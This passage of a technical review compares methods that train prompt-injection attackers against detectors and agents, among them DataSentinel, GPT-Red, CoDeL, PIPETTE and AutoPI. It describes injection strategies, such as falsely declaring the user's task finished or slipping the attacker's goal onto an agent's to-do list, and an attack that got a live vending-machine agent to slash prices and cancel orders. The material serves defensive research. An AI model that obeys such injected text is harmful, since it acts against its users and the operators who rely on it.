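When β = 1 and the classifier has only a 1% probability of labelling a text correctly, the generator becomes a hundred times more likely to write that text, relative to one the classifier is certain to label correctly. But if the original generator would have written the text once in a trillion attempts, it will still almost never appear in the classifier's training. It therefore seems safer to interpret the equilibrium classifier as the best defence against a generator that stays fairly close to where it began. Deng and colleagues interpret the equilibrium more broadly, as the classifier doing its best to detect all possible harmful inputs.

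On six benchmarks, DuoGuard's average F1 was 74.9 (out of 100) in English and 71.9 in German. LlamaGuard3, an openly available detector with 8 billion parameters, scored 63.4 and 61.3, although it did better than DuoGuard on two of the six English benchmarks. ShieldGemma, with 2 billion parameters, scored 43.1 in English. Both detectors were trained on different data from DuoGuard, so the comparison provides little evidence about the value of the loop.

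DuoGuard's progress between iterations is more relevant. Its scores in Spanish and German rose sharply after the first iteration and levelled off by the second. But only 13% of the new texts in the first iteration were in English, so the gain may have come largely from more Spanish and German training text. The main experiments don't include an untrained generator writing the same amount in the same languages, which would show whether training the generator contributed to the gain.

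### Hard examples and wrong labels

When a classifier's prediction doesn't match the label, either the example is hard or the label is wrong, and the generator gets the same reward in both cases.

Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem at Apple, as they describe in *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training*. They were training a 300-million-parameter classifier to detect harmful prompts, again not injections. After training it on three public datasets, they discarded the 20% of training examples with the highest loss as probable errors. They used the remaining examples with above-average loss to fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter generator. The generator wrote 10,000 new prompts, and they trained the classifier further on these. They then tried reinforcement learning, with the classifier's loss as the generator's reward.

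The table gives the classifier's results on ToxicChat, a collection of prompts from real users. The last column is the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision over all thresholds and is at most 1.

| Source of the classifier's training data | F1 | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaned public data | 0.686 | 0.737 |
| The same, plus prompts from the fine-tuned generator | 0.572 | 0.783 |
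| The same, with reinforcement learning of the generator | 0.566 | 0.776 |
| The same, with reinforcement learning applied twice | 0.470 | 0.694 |

Fine-tuning the generator improved the classifier's ranking of prompts but lowered its F1, which depends on the threshold. Reinforcement learning made both measures worse, and applying it a second time made them much worse. Ilin and colleagues read the generated prompts and found that the generator had been writing unsafe prompts under the label "safe" and safe ones under the label "unsafe". The classifier had often classified such prompts correctly until it was trained on the wrong labels.

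The paper's best results come from its final classifier, which leaves out the reinforcement learning, so despite the paper's title they are not evidence for training the two models against each other. On ToxicChat, the classifier's area under the curve was 0.783, compared with 0.755 for the best earlier detector the paper cites. But on a moderation dataset from OpenAI, it scored lower than that detector, at 0.751 compared with 0.887.

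DuoGuard has the same weakness in principle. Deng and colleagues try to limit it by using separate instructions for safe and unsafe seeds and by filtering the generated data. But deciding whether a text is harmful takes judgement, so a simple code check isn't enough, and the classifier being trained can't be used to decide either.

### A detector trained to fall for injections

Prompt injections avoid the labelling problem, because a program that inserts an instruction into a clean text can label the result as an attack without further checking. *DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) uses this to train a detector against attacks that adapt to it.

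DataSentinel's detector is a language model that is told to repeat a secret key, a random string of seven characters, and to ignore the text that follows, which is the text under inspection. If the key is missing from the output, something in the text has probably diverted the model, and the detector flags the text. This method, called known-answer detection, existed before DataSentinel. Liu and colleagues added training that makes the model more susceptible to injections, so that injected instructions divert it more reliably while clean text doesn't.

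The attacker in this game has two aims. The detector must still repeat the key, and the model behind the application must carry out the injected task. With g for the detector's model and f for the application's, the objective is

min_g { mean max_(x_c) [ −ℓ(k, g(x_c)) − α·ℓ(y_e, f(x_c)) ] + β · mean ℓ(k, g(x_t)) }

where x_c is an attacked text, x_t a clean one, k the key and y_e the answer the attacker wants. The loss ℓ is small when a model's output is close to the stated target. (The formula leaves out the instructions that precede each text.) The term with α excludes attacks that get past the detector but do nothing to the application. The term with β penalises false alarms.

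Training alternated between the attacks and the detector for three rounds. In each round, a search adjusted the attacks against the current detector, and then 500 updates adjusted the detector. Training used 500 summarisation tasks and took about three hours on one graphics processor, which cost $0.90 to rent.

Liu and colleagues tested the detector on seven language tasks, such as spam detection and grammar correction, with 35,700 attacked texts from nine published attacks. It missed at most 7% of the attacks in any combination of tasks. It raised one false alarm on 700 clean texts, which is excellent, but the true false-positive rate could still be as high as 0.8%. That range is too wide to be much help for an agent service in which attacks are rare. None of the tasks involved tools. Liu and colleagues also warn that the detector may flag harmless instructions in a text, and ordinary work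 email contains many of these.

To measure what alternating the training contributed, they trained a second version on one simple, fixed attack and then ran a new search against each version. The injected task was always sentiment analysis, or judging whether a text is positive or negative. The table shows the share of attacks each version missed when the user had a different task.

| User's task | No fine-tuning | Trained on a fixed attack | Trained in alternation |
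|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate sentence detection | 18% | 43% | 0% |
| Grammar correction | 29% | 31% | 3% |
| Hate detection | 34% | 24% | 6% |
| Natural language inference | 27% | 16% | 0% |
| Spam detection | 53% | 28% | 1% |
| Summarisation | 39% | 27% | 4% |

This is the clearest evidence that joint training can help a separate detector. On average, the detector missed 33% of attacks without fine-tuning, 28% after training on a fixed attack, and about 2% after training in alternation with the attacker. The fixed attack was the simplest one available, though. A large, varied set of fixed attacks would have been a fairer comparison and might have narrowed the gap.

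The detector's design seems to matter at least as much as alternation. Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned the same language model as an ordinary classifier, with and without alternation. Without alternation, the classifier flagged an average of 72% of clean texts and missed 34% of the attacks from one strong published method. Alternation reduced these rates to 53% and 29%, but the detector was still useless. Known-answer detection with no training had rates of 7% and 9%.

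### GPT-Red and its forerunner

The largest experiments in joint training concern agents. In December 2025, OpenAI described a forerunner of GPT-Red, the attacker that found the resignation email. The company used reinforcement learning to train it against the agent in the Atlas browser. Before committing to an attack, it could send a draft to a simulator, which ran the agent on the draft and returned a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. This gave it an advantage over outsiders, who don't see the agent's reasoning.

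OpenAI then trained new versions of the agent against its best attacker, prioritizing the attacks that still worked. It gave no success rates, but it reported attacks that led the agent through tens or hundreds of steps, and strategies that had not appeared in its human red teaming or in outside reports.

In July 2026, Wallace and colleagues introduced GPT-Red, which applies the same idea at a much larger scale. They started from GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time, and used about as much computing power as the company uses for reinforcement learning on a production model. They trained GPT-Red against agents and chat models that had to resist its attacks without help from a separate detector.

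Such an attacker needs many situations to practise in. To create them, Wallace and colleagues converted OpenAI's large existing stock of ordinary tasks for training agents to browse, write code or handle email. The program interrupts the agent at a tool call and lets the attacker edit part of what the agent is about to read, such as the body of an email, a search result or a file. In some tasks, the attacker has to put its attack in an image.

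The attacker may change only a single tool response or a set of non-privileged files. A file of the user's standing instructions to the agent, for example, is off limits. The attacker usually sees the user's latest message and the original content at the place where the attack will go. Training then repeats seven steps:

1. The program picks a task, with its conversation and files, and a defender.
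2. It picks a place for the attack and a goal, such as sending a secret key to an outside address, and tells the attacker what it is allowed to know.
3. The attacker drafts attacks, tries them on the defender and submits one. The program discards the trial runs.
4. The program checks that the attack is valid, and an invalid attack earns a reward of 0.
5. The program inserts the attack, and the defender carries on from that point.
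6. The program calculates the rewards. The attacker's depends on reaching its goal, and the defender's on resisting the attack and completing the user's task.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

In the step 3 trials, the attacker writes a draft to a file and passes it to a query tool. The tool runs the defender on the draft and returns the defender's actions and feedback from judge models, often along with the probabilities the defender gave to each token. The attacker can then edit the file or write code that produces variants. To measure the tool's value separately from the training, Wallace and colleagues gave it to an untrained attacker and compared the results with those of independent attempts. For the same number of queries, revising drafts produced at least one success in more of the test cases, and the gap widened as the number of queries grew.

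The attacker's training depends on the validity checks in step 4, just as a detector's training depends on correct labels. Without them, the attacker could earn rewards for changes that no real attacker could make. Code and language models check, for instance, that an altered tool response keeps its expected format and length. If the attacker replaces an image, the facts the user needs must still be there. For jailbreaks, the program rejects conversations that no plausible user would have, and requests that already contain the forbidden material and only ask for a translation.

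### Many defenders

In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often showed mode collapse, repeating a few successful strategies. Wallace and colleagues found that adding defenders with different strengths encouraged it to look for each one's particular weakness. When they trained an attacker against nine defenders and replayed the attacks it had found for each one against the other eight, many didn't work.

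Those nine defenders were frozen, so the variety came from having several opponents. A developer who can't train an attacker and defender together could still get this benefit by collecting attacks against several fixed models or detectors.

Wallace and colleagues also tested whether defenders improve more when the attacker is learning too. They trained defenders against an untrained attacker, an untrained attacker with the query tool, and an attacker that learned alongside the defender. They then measured resistance to held-out direct injections, in which the user's own message tries to override the developer's instructions. The defender trained against the learning attacker improved fastest and ended up the most resistant.

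This is good evidence for training the attacker, but less clear evidence for training both sides together. Comparing against an attacker trained in advance and then frozen would have tested that more directly. Wallace and colleagues mention that attackers trained on their own were strong against the defender they had trained against, weaker against others and more prone to mode collapse, but they don't show the data.

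### How good an attacker GPT-Red became

OpenAI ran all the comparisons between GPT-Red and other attackers. The main one used scenarios from a public competition in late 2025, in which people wrote indirect prompt injections. Wallace and colleagues removed the human attacks, had the models write new ones and tested those on GPT-5.1. With a single attempt and no access to the target, GPT-5.5 had about the same average success rate as the human red-teamers. With the query tool, it did considerably better, and GPT-Red did best. So some of GPT-Red's lead over people comes from the tool rather than the training. Wallace and colleagues also caution that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would miss.

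Another comparison used ten data-theft tasks against a coding agent running on GPT-5.4 mini, with three runs for each attacker. GPT-5.5 did about as well as GPT-Red on the easier tasks but then stopped making progress, while GPT-Red kept finding attacks.

GPT-Red also attacked a live AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office, built by the company Andon Labs. After practising on a simulation, it got the real machine's agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it at the same price, and cancel another customer's order. This shows that an attack developed in a simulation can work on a real system, at least against this one agent.

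OpenAI had GPT-Red generate attacks for training GPT-5.6, which then resisted more than half of the attacks in each of several held-out sets. Developers could also train a detector on attacks from GPT-Red, even if the detector played no part in GPT-Red's own training.

### Attacks that take effect late

In *CODEL*, Yang, Ou and colleagues (2026) also train an agent, but they direct the search towards attacks with delayed effects. They did so after rewriting a benchmark's attacks to act a few steps later and finding that several defences did worse against them.

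They define an attack's latency as Λ = t_dev − t_inj, where t_inj is the round in which the injected text appears and t_dev the round in which the agent first departs from the user's task. Dividing this by the length of the run (or of a clean run of the same task, if that is longer) gives a value Λ̃ between 0 and 1. A Monte Carlo tree search then chooses the round for the injection, the method and the wording, with a language model proposing the candidates. The value of each node is

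(successes / trials) × mean Λ̃ + C · √(ln N / n)

which is the UCB1 rule with latency built into the score. Suppose a task takes ten rounds. An attack that succeeds in eight of ten trials and acts after one round scores 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 before the exploration bonus. One that succeeds in only three of ten but acts after five rounds scores 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, so the search prefers it.

After each search, the agent learns from the attacks that got through. It earns 2 points for refusing an injection and loses 8 for obeying it. It also earns 1.2 points for a step that advances the user's task and loses 2.5 for a wasted one. Refusing the attack and dropping the task therefore scores −0.5, while refusing it and continuing the task scores 3.2. By default, a quarter of the training prompts contain no attack, which helps preserve the agent's ordinary skills.

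Across three benchmarks and two base models, Yang and colleagues report that the attack success rate fell from 0.364 to 0.042. The agent completed the user's task under attack at a rate of 0.831, compared with 0.602 for the strongest of nine other defences. Without attacks, its completion rate was 0.779. Attacks shouldn't help an agent finish its work, so the rates with and without attacks probably come from different mixtures of tasks. The fall in attack success reflects the whole method, including a first stage of ordinary supervised training, so it doesn't measure the effect of alternating attacker and defender training alone.

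### Cycling and forgetting

Two models that learn from each other can also cycle through the same strategies without lasting improvement. Suppose there are two attack strategies, A and B, and a small detector that catches A with probability q and B with probability 1 − q. If the detector trains only on the latest attacks, it learns to catch A, the attacker switches to B, the detector learns to catch B but gets worse at catching A, and the attacker switches back. Each update looks like a success when the developer tests it on the latest attacks, even though the other strategy still gets past the detector.

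If the old attacks stay in the detector's training data, the attacker succeeds about half of the time instead of every time. When the detector has trained on n_A attacks of one kind and n_B of the other, its log loss is −n_A log q − n_B log(1 − q), which is smallest at q = n_A / (n_A + n_B). An attacker that always picks the strategy the detector catches less often will keep the two counts nearly equal, so q settles near one half. A larger detector might learn to catch both strategies, as long as both remain in its training data.

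DuoGuard follows this approach. Its training set keeps every text the classifier has misclassified, and each retraining starts from scratch. DataSentinel's detector trains only on the current round's attacks, so it could forget what it learned in earlier rounds. Three rounds may be too few for this to matter, though, and tests on simple published attacks showed no sign of it.

CoDeL keeps its memory on the attacker's side, in search-tree counts that carry over from round to round even though the agent has changed. If an attack succeeded in eight of ten trials against an earlier version of the agent, it takes another thirty failures to bring its recorded success rate down to 20%. The search may waste effort on attacks the agent has already learned to resist, but it will return to old attacks fairly soon if the agent loses that resistance.

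GPT-Red's training also kept old opponents, including earlier OpenAI models up to GPT-5.5 as defenders. In a smaller run, Wallace and colleagues saw the attacker's success rate dip whenever the defender learned to resist a strategy and recover when the attacker found another. The same dips would appear whether training was making progress or cycling, so they also tested attackers saved at different points in the run against earlier and later defenders. Later attackers did better against nearly all of them, as expected if training was making progress. This run used chat tasks with conflicting instructions, so it is weaker evidence about agents that use tools.

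### A contest can be too narrow

Even without cycling, the two sides only explore the attacks that the rules and rewards allow. DuoGuard's generator rewrites seed texts, and CoDeL's search gives little credit to attacks that act immediately. GPT-Red can't practise attacks that depend on changing two separate tool responses. A low attack success rate at the end of training may therefore reflect those limits rather than a robust defender.

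DataSentinel's error rates came close to zero after three rounds of training, in which every attack contained an injected instruction. When the user's task and the attacker's were both sentiment analysis, an attack could change the answer without an instruction, and the detector missed 87% of the attacks. The version trained on a fixed attack missed 96%, so training attacker and defender against each other helped very little with this kind of attack.

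## Why can a larger collection of successful attacks give a weaker defence?

Developers usually judge an attack search by how often it succeeds, but a search that finds more attacks can supply worse training data. The PIPETTE study (He et al.) trained agents on the attacks from two searches, and in three of four comparisons the agent trained on the larger collection was easier to hijack. The study trained no separate detectors, so the result is only a hypothesis for them.

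### Two collections, four comparisons

The two searches were RL-Hammer and PISmith, which both train an attacker by reinforcement learning. Both targeted agents running on two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. He and colleagues ran each search for 250 training steps on 560 pairs of user task and attacker goal from AgentDyn, an extension of AgentDojo. They saved every injection that worked during training.

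| | RL-Hammer | PISmith |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B: task pairs broken at least once | 33.39% | 68.75% |
| Qwen3-4B: attacks collected | 4,282 | 7,132 |
| Llama-3.1-8B: task pairs broken at least once | 25.18% | 27.32% |
| Llama-3.1-8B: attacks collected | 1,671 | 1,783 |

They then trained each model on each collection in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the agent is given an attacked task and learns to repeat the actions the original model took on the clean version. In reinforcement learning, the agent acts for itself and earns a reward of 1 only if it finishes the user's task without carrying out the attacker's goal.

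The test used 40 AgentDojo task pairs and three attacks not used in training. These were the genetic search on a grid, TAP, and ChatInject, a fixed attack that imitates chat formatting. The table gives the highest of the three attack success rates, with the number of task pairs (out of 40) on which the attack achieved the attacker's goal.

| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
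|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% (11) | 47.5% (19) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% (10) | 27.5% (11) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised | 15.0% (6) | 20.0% (8) |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 15.0% (6) | 12.5% (5) |

Help Net Security, in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, called this a small, tough test. Only the first row has a gap of more than two task pairs. Even there, two equally robust agents, each tested on its own random set of 40 task pairs, would differ by eight or more pairs about 8% of the time. The Llama rows also show little about the effect of size, because the two Llama collections are nearly equal in size. On Qwen3-4B, PISmith's collection is much larger, and training on it produced the weaker agent under one training method and a slightly stronger one under the other. So the study is decent evidence that more attacks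 don't guarantee a stronger agent, but it does little to show that they weaken one.

The agents' ability to do ordinary tasks also complicates the comparison, because an agent that completes fewer tasks for its user may also complete fewer for an attacker. Supervised fine-tuning on either collection cut the share of clean tasks that the Llama agent completed from 40.21% to about 16%. Differences in ability could also explain part of the largest gap, which is between the two Qwen agents trained with reinforcement learning. The one trained on RL-Hammer's attacks completed 54.64% of clean tasks, while the more easily hijacked one completed 60.82%.

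He and colleagues chose the 40 task pairs because fixed attacks had already worked on them against the undefended Qwen3-4B, so the percentages don't estimate how often the agents would fail in general.

There is some other evidence that training on a narrow set of attacks can make an agent more vulnerable to attacks outside that set. In an earlier paper, *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen3-4B agent on fixed attack templates and attacks from RL-Hammer. The RL-Hammer attacks clustered around two templates. One family of unseen attacks succeeded in 25.7% of test cases before training and 30.7% after it. But the average success rate across all five unseen families fell from 33.3% to 19.6%.

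*AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) cites a similar case from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5. Training the model to recognise injections in tool results made early versions more likely to follow instructions planted in text that a user pastes.

### How an attacker settles on one strategy

He and colleagues attribute the PIPETTE result partly to mode collapse. Once an attacker finds a strategy that works, it earns reward by reusing it on task after task, so its extra successes may be more copies of a known attack.

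A toy model shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose an attacker starts by using strategies A and B equally often, and A works in 60% of attempts and B in 20%. In each round, the attacker's relative use of each strategy is multiplied by its success rate, a crude stand-in for reinforcement learning. The ratio of A to B then triples every round and reaches 243 to 1 after five. The overall success rate rises from 40% to almost 60%, so the search appears to be improving. B still works as often as before, but new attacks hardly ever use it. Running the search for longer makes the collection bigger but adds little that would teach an agent to resist B.

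GPT-Red's developers had the same problem and reduced it by training against many defenders. RL-Hammer and PISmith counter it by encouraging the attacker to vary its text, but He et al. argue that these countermeasures measure the wrong thing.

PISmith's entropy bonus, for example, can reward an attacker for rewording a single strategy. An attacker with one strategy and five places to choose among ten equally likely phrasings can produce 100,000 different texts, with an entropy of 5 × log₂ 10, or 16.6 bits. An attacker with ten equally likely strategies and one fixed wording for each has an entropy of only 3.3 bits. The first attacker gets the larger bonus, although the second would teach a defender far more. According to He and colleagues, PISmith also reduces the bonus once the average reward passes a threshold, so the pressure to explore weakens as soon as one strategy works well.

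Wen and colleagues tried two other rewards for variety with RL-Hammer. One rewarded low word overlap between attacks, and the other rewarded distance between their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes to be similar for texts with similar content. The attacker earned both rewards by changing capitalization and wording or by adding irrelevant text, without changing its strategy.

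Embedding distance can be a poor measure of how different two attacks are, even when the attacker isn't exploiting it. An injection about a bank transfer and one about a calendar invitation can be far apart because their subjects differ, even though both claim that the user's task is finished. Two injections about the same transfer can be close together but work in different ways.

### Rewarding new strategies

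To address this problem, PIPETTE compares descriptions of how attacks work. It adapts this approach from *Adversarial Déjà Vu* (2026), a paper on jailbreaks, which hypothesizes that new attacks mostly reuse and recombine the skills found in old ones. If the same is true of injections, a list of strategies taken from known attacks could account for many attacks that nobody has seen yet.

First, a language model reads each successful attack and writes one or more strategy records. A record has a short name, the passage it refers to, and an explanation of how that passage redirects the agent, with the particular task left out. An embedding model turns each explanation into a vector of length 1. With these vectors as the columns of a matrix X, the program solves

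min_(D,Γ) ½‖X − DΓ‖² + α‖Γ‖₁

where no column of D may be longer than 1. D is the dictionary. It has 32 columns, and each stands for one basic strategy. Γ holds the amounts of each column needed to rebuild each explanation. The first term is large when the rebuilt vectors are far from the originals, and the second is large when the explanations need many columns. Near-duplicate explanations therefore tend to share a column, while an attack that mixes two strategies can use two.

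Readers can't interpret a column of numbers directly, so the program finds the records that contribute most to it, and a language model uses them to write a name and description. One basic strategy found this way is to pretend that the user's task is over and then reset the agent's instructions. Another is to present the attacker's goal as an item already on the agent's to-do list.

To judge how familiar a new attack is, the program takes the vector x of its explanation and solves

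min_γ ½‖x − Dγ‖² + λ‖γ‖₁

The five largest entries of γ identify the most relevant strategies. A second language model, the grader, then rates how fully these strategies explain the attack on a scale from 1 to 5. The Explainability Score (ES) is this rating rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and averaged if the attack has several records.

The grader splits an attack into parts, gives critical parts a weight of 2 and others a weight of 1, and calculates the share of the total weight covered by the known strategies in the dictionary. Suppose an attack claims that the task is finished (critical), adds its goal to the to-do list (critical) and uses a polite tone (not critical). If the dictionary covers all three parts, the mark is 5 and ES is 1. If it covers everything except the tone, coverage is 4/5, the mark is 3 and ES is 0.5. If it covers only the claim that the task is finished, coverage is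 2/5 and the mark would be 2, but it drops to 1 because the dictionary lacks a critical part, and ES is 0.

The reward for coverage is

r_cov = s × (1 − ES)

where s is 1 if the attack succeeded and 0 if it failed. Without s, the attacker could earn the reward by writing nonsense that no known strategy resembles. The check applies to the attack as a whole, though, so an attacker might keep its old strategy and attach a novel part that does none of the work.

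PIPETTE computes a separate GRPO advantage for each reward and adds them up, with a weight of 1 for success and 0.5 for coverage. (A small reward for correct format makes no difference when every attack has the right format.) Take a group of six attacks in which two succeed with a familiar strategy, one succeeds with a new one, and three fail:

| Attack | Success advantage | Coverage advantage | Weighted total |
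|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds, new strategy (ES = 0) | +1 | +2.24 | +2.12 |
| Succeeds, familiar strategy (ES = 1) | +1 | −0.45 | +0.78 |
| Fails | −1 | −0.45 | −1.22 |

The attacker still gains from a familiar strategy but learns almost three times as strongly from the new one. With the coverage reward, the attacker can also learn when all six attacks succeed, as long as their coverage scores differ.

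The program rebuilds the dictionary every 25 steps, keeping the old records and adding those from successful attacks with an ES below 0.5. If the dictionary never changed, the attacker could find one new strategy and repeat it for the rest of the run. If the program dropped the old records, the attacker could return to earlier strategies and be rewarded for them again.

### What the reward achieved

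He and colleagues used the same score to look for mode collapse in the three collections. They built dictionaries from each collection as it grew and measured how well the dictionaries accounted for unseen ChatInject attacks. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's average score levelled off at about 0.20, while PIPETTE's reached about 0.60. PISmith's stayed flat or gradually fell.

A collection that only grows can't lose a strategy, so the downward drift in its score must come from the way the dictionary summarises it. He and colleagues suggest that repeated strategies may dominate the reconstruction term. PISmith's collection could therefore be less narrow than it appears, because it may contain rare strategies that the dictionary's 32 columns fail to represent.

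Training on PIPETTE's attacks gave the lowest worst-case attack success rate in all four comparisons. With reinforcement learning, the rate was 20.0% on Qwen3-4B and 10.0% on Llama-3.1-8B, and with supervised fine-tuning it was 2.5% and 5.0%. PIPETTE also had the largest collections, with 8,299 attacks on Qwen3-4B and 2,112 on Llama-3.1-8B, so a larger collection does not always give a weaker defence.

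It is harder to tell how much of the gain came from the coverage reward. PIPETTE drew twelve task pairs at each training step, while RL-Hammer and PISmith each drew four. Over 250 steps, PIPETTE made 3,000 draws and the other two made 1,000 each, so PIPETTE's attacks may also cover more tasks and goals. He and colleagues acknowledge the differences in sampling and size, and don't claim that low coverage is the only cause of the gap.

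In a closer comparison from the earlier paper, He et al. ran RL-Hammer with and without a dictionary reward, split each run into five phases, and trained a fresh agent on the attacks from each phase. Without the reward, ASR under ChatInject rose from 20.0% for the first phase's agent to 25.0% for the last. With it, ASR fell from 50.0% to 20.0%. The trends favour the reward, but the runs ended only five points apart, and the one with the reward started much worse.

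The complete PIPETTE method also changes how the agent learns. Before each action, the agent reasons about whether the latest data contains an attempt to redirect it, and whether each planned tool call serves the user's request. A further reward applies to single tokens y:

r_tok(y) = log [ p(y | told to ignore the injection) / p(y | told to obey it) ]

Suppose the agent would write a token with probability 0.6 when told to ignore the injection and 0.1 when told to obey it. Then r_tok is log(0.6/0.1), or about 1.8, and training makes the token more likely. Scoring each token gives the agent more specific feedback than one verdict on a long task.

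In an ablation on Qwen3-4B, plain reinforcement learning on PIPETTE's attacks produced most of the security gain. It cut the attack success rate under ChatInject from 46.19% to 3.57%, and the complete method cut it to 1.43%. The complete method's additions mattered more for usefulness, raising the share of clean tasks completed from 59.79% with plain reinforcement learning to 64.95%. The untrained model completed 61.86%.

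The next table compares the finished agents with other trained defences on the 40 selected task pairs. ASR is the share of pairs on which a search of about 250 attempts found at least one successful attack.

| Model and defence | ASR, TAP | ASR, genetic search | Clean tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, none | 7.5% | 17.5% | 40.21% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Meta-SecAlign | 2.5% | 12.5% | 29.90% |
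| Llama-3.1-8B, PIPETTE | 0% | 2.5% | 41.24% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, none | 40.0% | 70.0% | 93.81% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, SecOPD | 15.0% | 30.0% | 84.54% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, PIPETTE | 2.5% | 5.0% | 92.78% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, built-in training only | 50.0% | 92.5% | 50.52% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, PIPETTE | 5.0% | 10.0% | 49.48% |

These are large improvements, and ordinary work suffered little, though under attack the Qwen3.6-27B agent finished 87.5% to 90% of its users' tasks, down from 97.5%. A 4-billion-parameter model wrote the test attacks, using standard prompts that didn't mention PIPETTE, so a stronger attacker might do better. PIPETTE also searches only once, against the untrained model, so it would miss any weakness that the training introduces.

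### Starting from a list of techniques

AutoPI, by Damianakis and Psounis, also seeks variety, but without training an attacker. It starts from a list of strategies, whereas PIPETTE builds its list from the attacks it finds. AutoPI's list comes from a taxonomy called PIAtlas, which sorts injections by how the text is constructed, into six classes, 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques. For each pair of user task and attacker goal, AutoPI tries one fixed attack and then has a language model write an attack for every sub-technique. It rewrites each failed attack up to three times, using a judge's diagnosis of what went wrong. The search stops at the first success, after at most 1 + 132 × 4 = 529 attempts.

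A list of techniques can make a search try some that a trained attacker would have abandoned early, but it can't direct the search to a technique that nobody has listed. PIPETTE's dictionary can represent an unlisted technique if the attacker finds it by chance.

Damianakis and Psounis compared AutoPI with PIMiner and with Climbing the Hill, an attacker trained by reinforcement learning against increasingly robust targets. The figures below are for AgentDojo agents running on Qwen3.6-35B. The success rates are from a comparison in which each attacker used the same amount of compute. The technique counts are from a separate test in which the other attackers had more attempts.

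| Attacker | Task pairs broken | Techniques that worked, of 34 | Techniques among 98 successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climbing the Hill | 84.1% | 21 | 16.5 |
| AutoPI, rewriting the fixed attack only | 68.2% | 20 | 14.9 |
| PIMiner | 57.3% | 22 | 20.4 |
| AutoPI, full sweep | 42.9% | 31 | 22.9 |

The attacker from Climbing the Hill had the most successes, but its attacks were among the least varied, and more than 99% of the successful ones included a claim of authority. AutoPI broke more task pairs when it skipped the sweep, but it used fewer techniques. A developer therefore has to choose between finding many successful attacks and finding varied ones.

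AutoPI's lead in variety is less certain than the third column suggests. With 98 successes from each attacker, AutoPI covers only 2.5 more techniques than PIMiner. On IPI Arena, a smaller benchmark, PIMiner leads, with eight successes covering 16.9 techniques compared with AutoPI's 8.8. Each PIMiner attack there combines about five techniques, while AutoPI's attacks usually use one or two. Such combinations may not be as useful for training, because a detector could learn to flag only the most recognisable of the five techniques.

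Against Claude Haiku 5.5, the hardest target, the full sweep succeeded on 6 of 97 task pairs, the two competing trained attackers on 5 each, and the fixed attack alone on 4. Damianakis and Psounis report a 20% to 50% higher attack success rate than recent attackers on this target, a difference of one or two task pairs.

They didn't train a defender on AutoPI's attacks, but they report that in the jailbreak research behind PIPETTE's dictionary, models resisted unseen attacks better when the training attacks covered more skills and the number of attacks stayed the same. The PIPETTE comparison didn't control for the number of attacks in this way.

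### Can a language model count strategies?

Both methods depend on a language model to identify which strategy an attack uses. In PIPETTE, a 1.7-billion-parameter model writes the records and a 14-billion-parameter model grades them. He and colleagues haven't compared the grader's marks with human judgement. Grading errors affect both the measurement and the search, because the attacker's reward comes from the same score.

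AutoPI's labels were checked more thoroughly. Three separate calls to Claude Opus 5.5 labelled each attack with the attacker's identity withheld, and a label normally counted if two calls agreed on it. Average overlap between the calls' labels was 0.84 for sub-techniques, 0.90 for techniques and 0.96 for classes, where 1 is complete agreement. But the same model can repeat a mistake in all three calls, so agreement alone doesn't show that the labels are accurate.

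To check accuracy, one author settled 120 disputed labels on 64 sample attacks. Measured against the settled labels, a single call had a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.87 for sub-techniques. Those figures are probably somewhat too high, because the author ruled only on labels that the calls disagreed about, so any mistake that all of them made would count as correct.

The labels were more reliable than the attacker's instructions. Among the task pairs that AutoPI's sweep broke, only 73% of the successful attacks used the sub-technique the attacker was told to use, so a developer who counted instructions would overstate what the search had tested.

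Small labelling errors can greatly inflate coverage, because a technique counts as covered after a single success. Suppose an attacker has 400 successes and never uses a certain technique, but the labeller wrongly reports it in 1% of them. The chance that the technique counts as covered is 1 − 0.99^400, or 98%. Requiring two of three labellers to agree cuts this to about 11% if their errors are independent, though errors from three calls to one model won't be fully independent. Labelling errors add more false coverage for an attacker with more successes, so they probably don't explain AutoPI's lead over Climbing the Hill.

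Missing labels are another source of bias. The model provider's safety filter blocked 5.2% of the labelling calls, and Damianakis and Psounis left out attacks with fewer than two sets of labels. On AgentDojo with Qwen3.6-35B, excluding these attacks removed 10% of the task pairs that PIMiner had broken and 5% of those that Climbing the Hill had broken, which could have slightly lowered both methods' coverage.

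On this evidence, the labels seem good enough to distinguish a collection with a handful of techniques from one with dozens, but they are too rough to confirm a difference of two or three. A developer should have people check any technique represented by only one or two attacks.

### Testing the idea on a detector

The argument for varied strategies may apply less well to detectors than to agents. A detector that reads incoming content learns from features of the text, so rewordings that add nothing when training an agent could still help train a small classifier that relies heavily on vocabulary. A detector might also fail to distinguish two strategies that affect an agent differently.

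A controlled test would therefore have to vary the collection's size, strategies and wording separately. A developer could train the same detector on four sets: 2,000 attacks with four strategies, 8,000 with the same four, 2,000 with twenty, and 8,000 with those twenty. The sets would have to match in attacker goals, tasks, text lengths, harmless examples and the range of wordings within each strategy. Another pair of sets could use the same strategies and differ only in how much the wording varies. People would need to check a sample of the strategy labels, since a set labelled as having four strategies may contain more.

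For the test, the developer would keep whole attack strategies out of every training set, because testing on new wordings of known strategies could hide the difference between the detectors. The developer would set each detector's threshold to give the same false-positive rate on separate harmless data. An adaptive search with the same budget against each detector would show whether the advantage remains when an attacker adapts to the detector. The developer should also repeat the training several times with different random starts.

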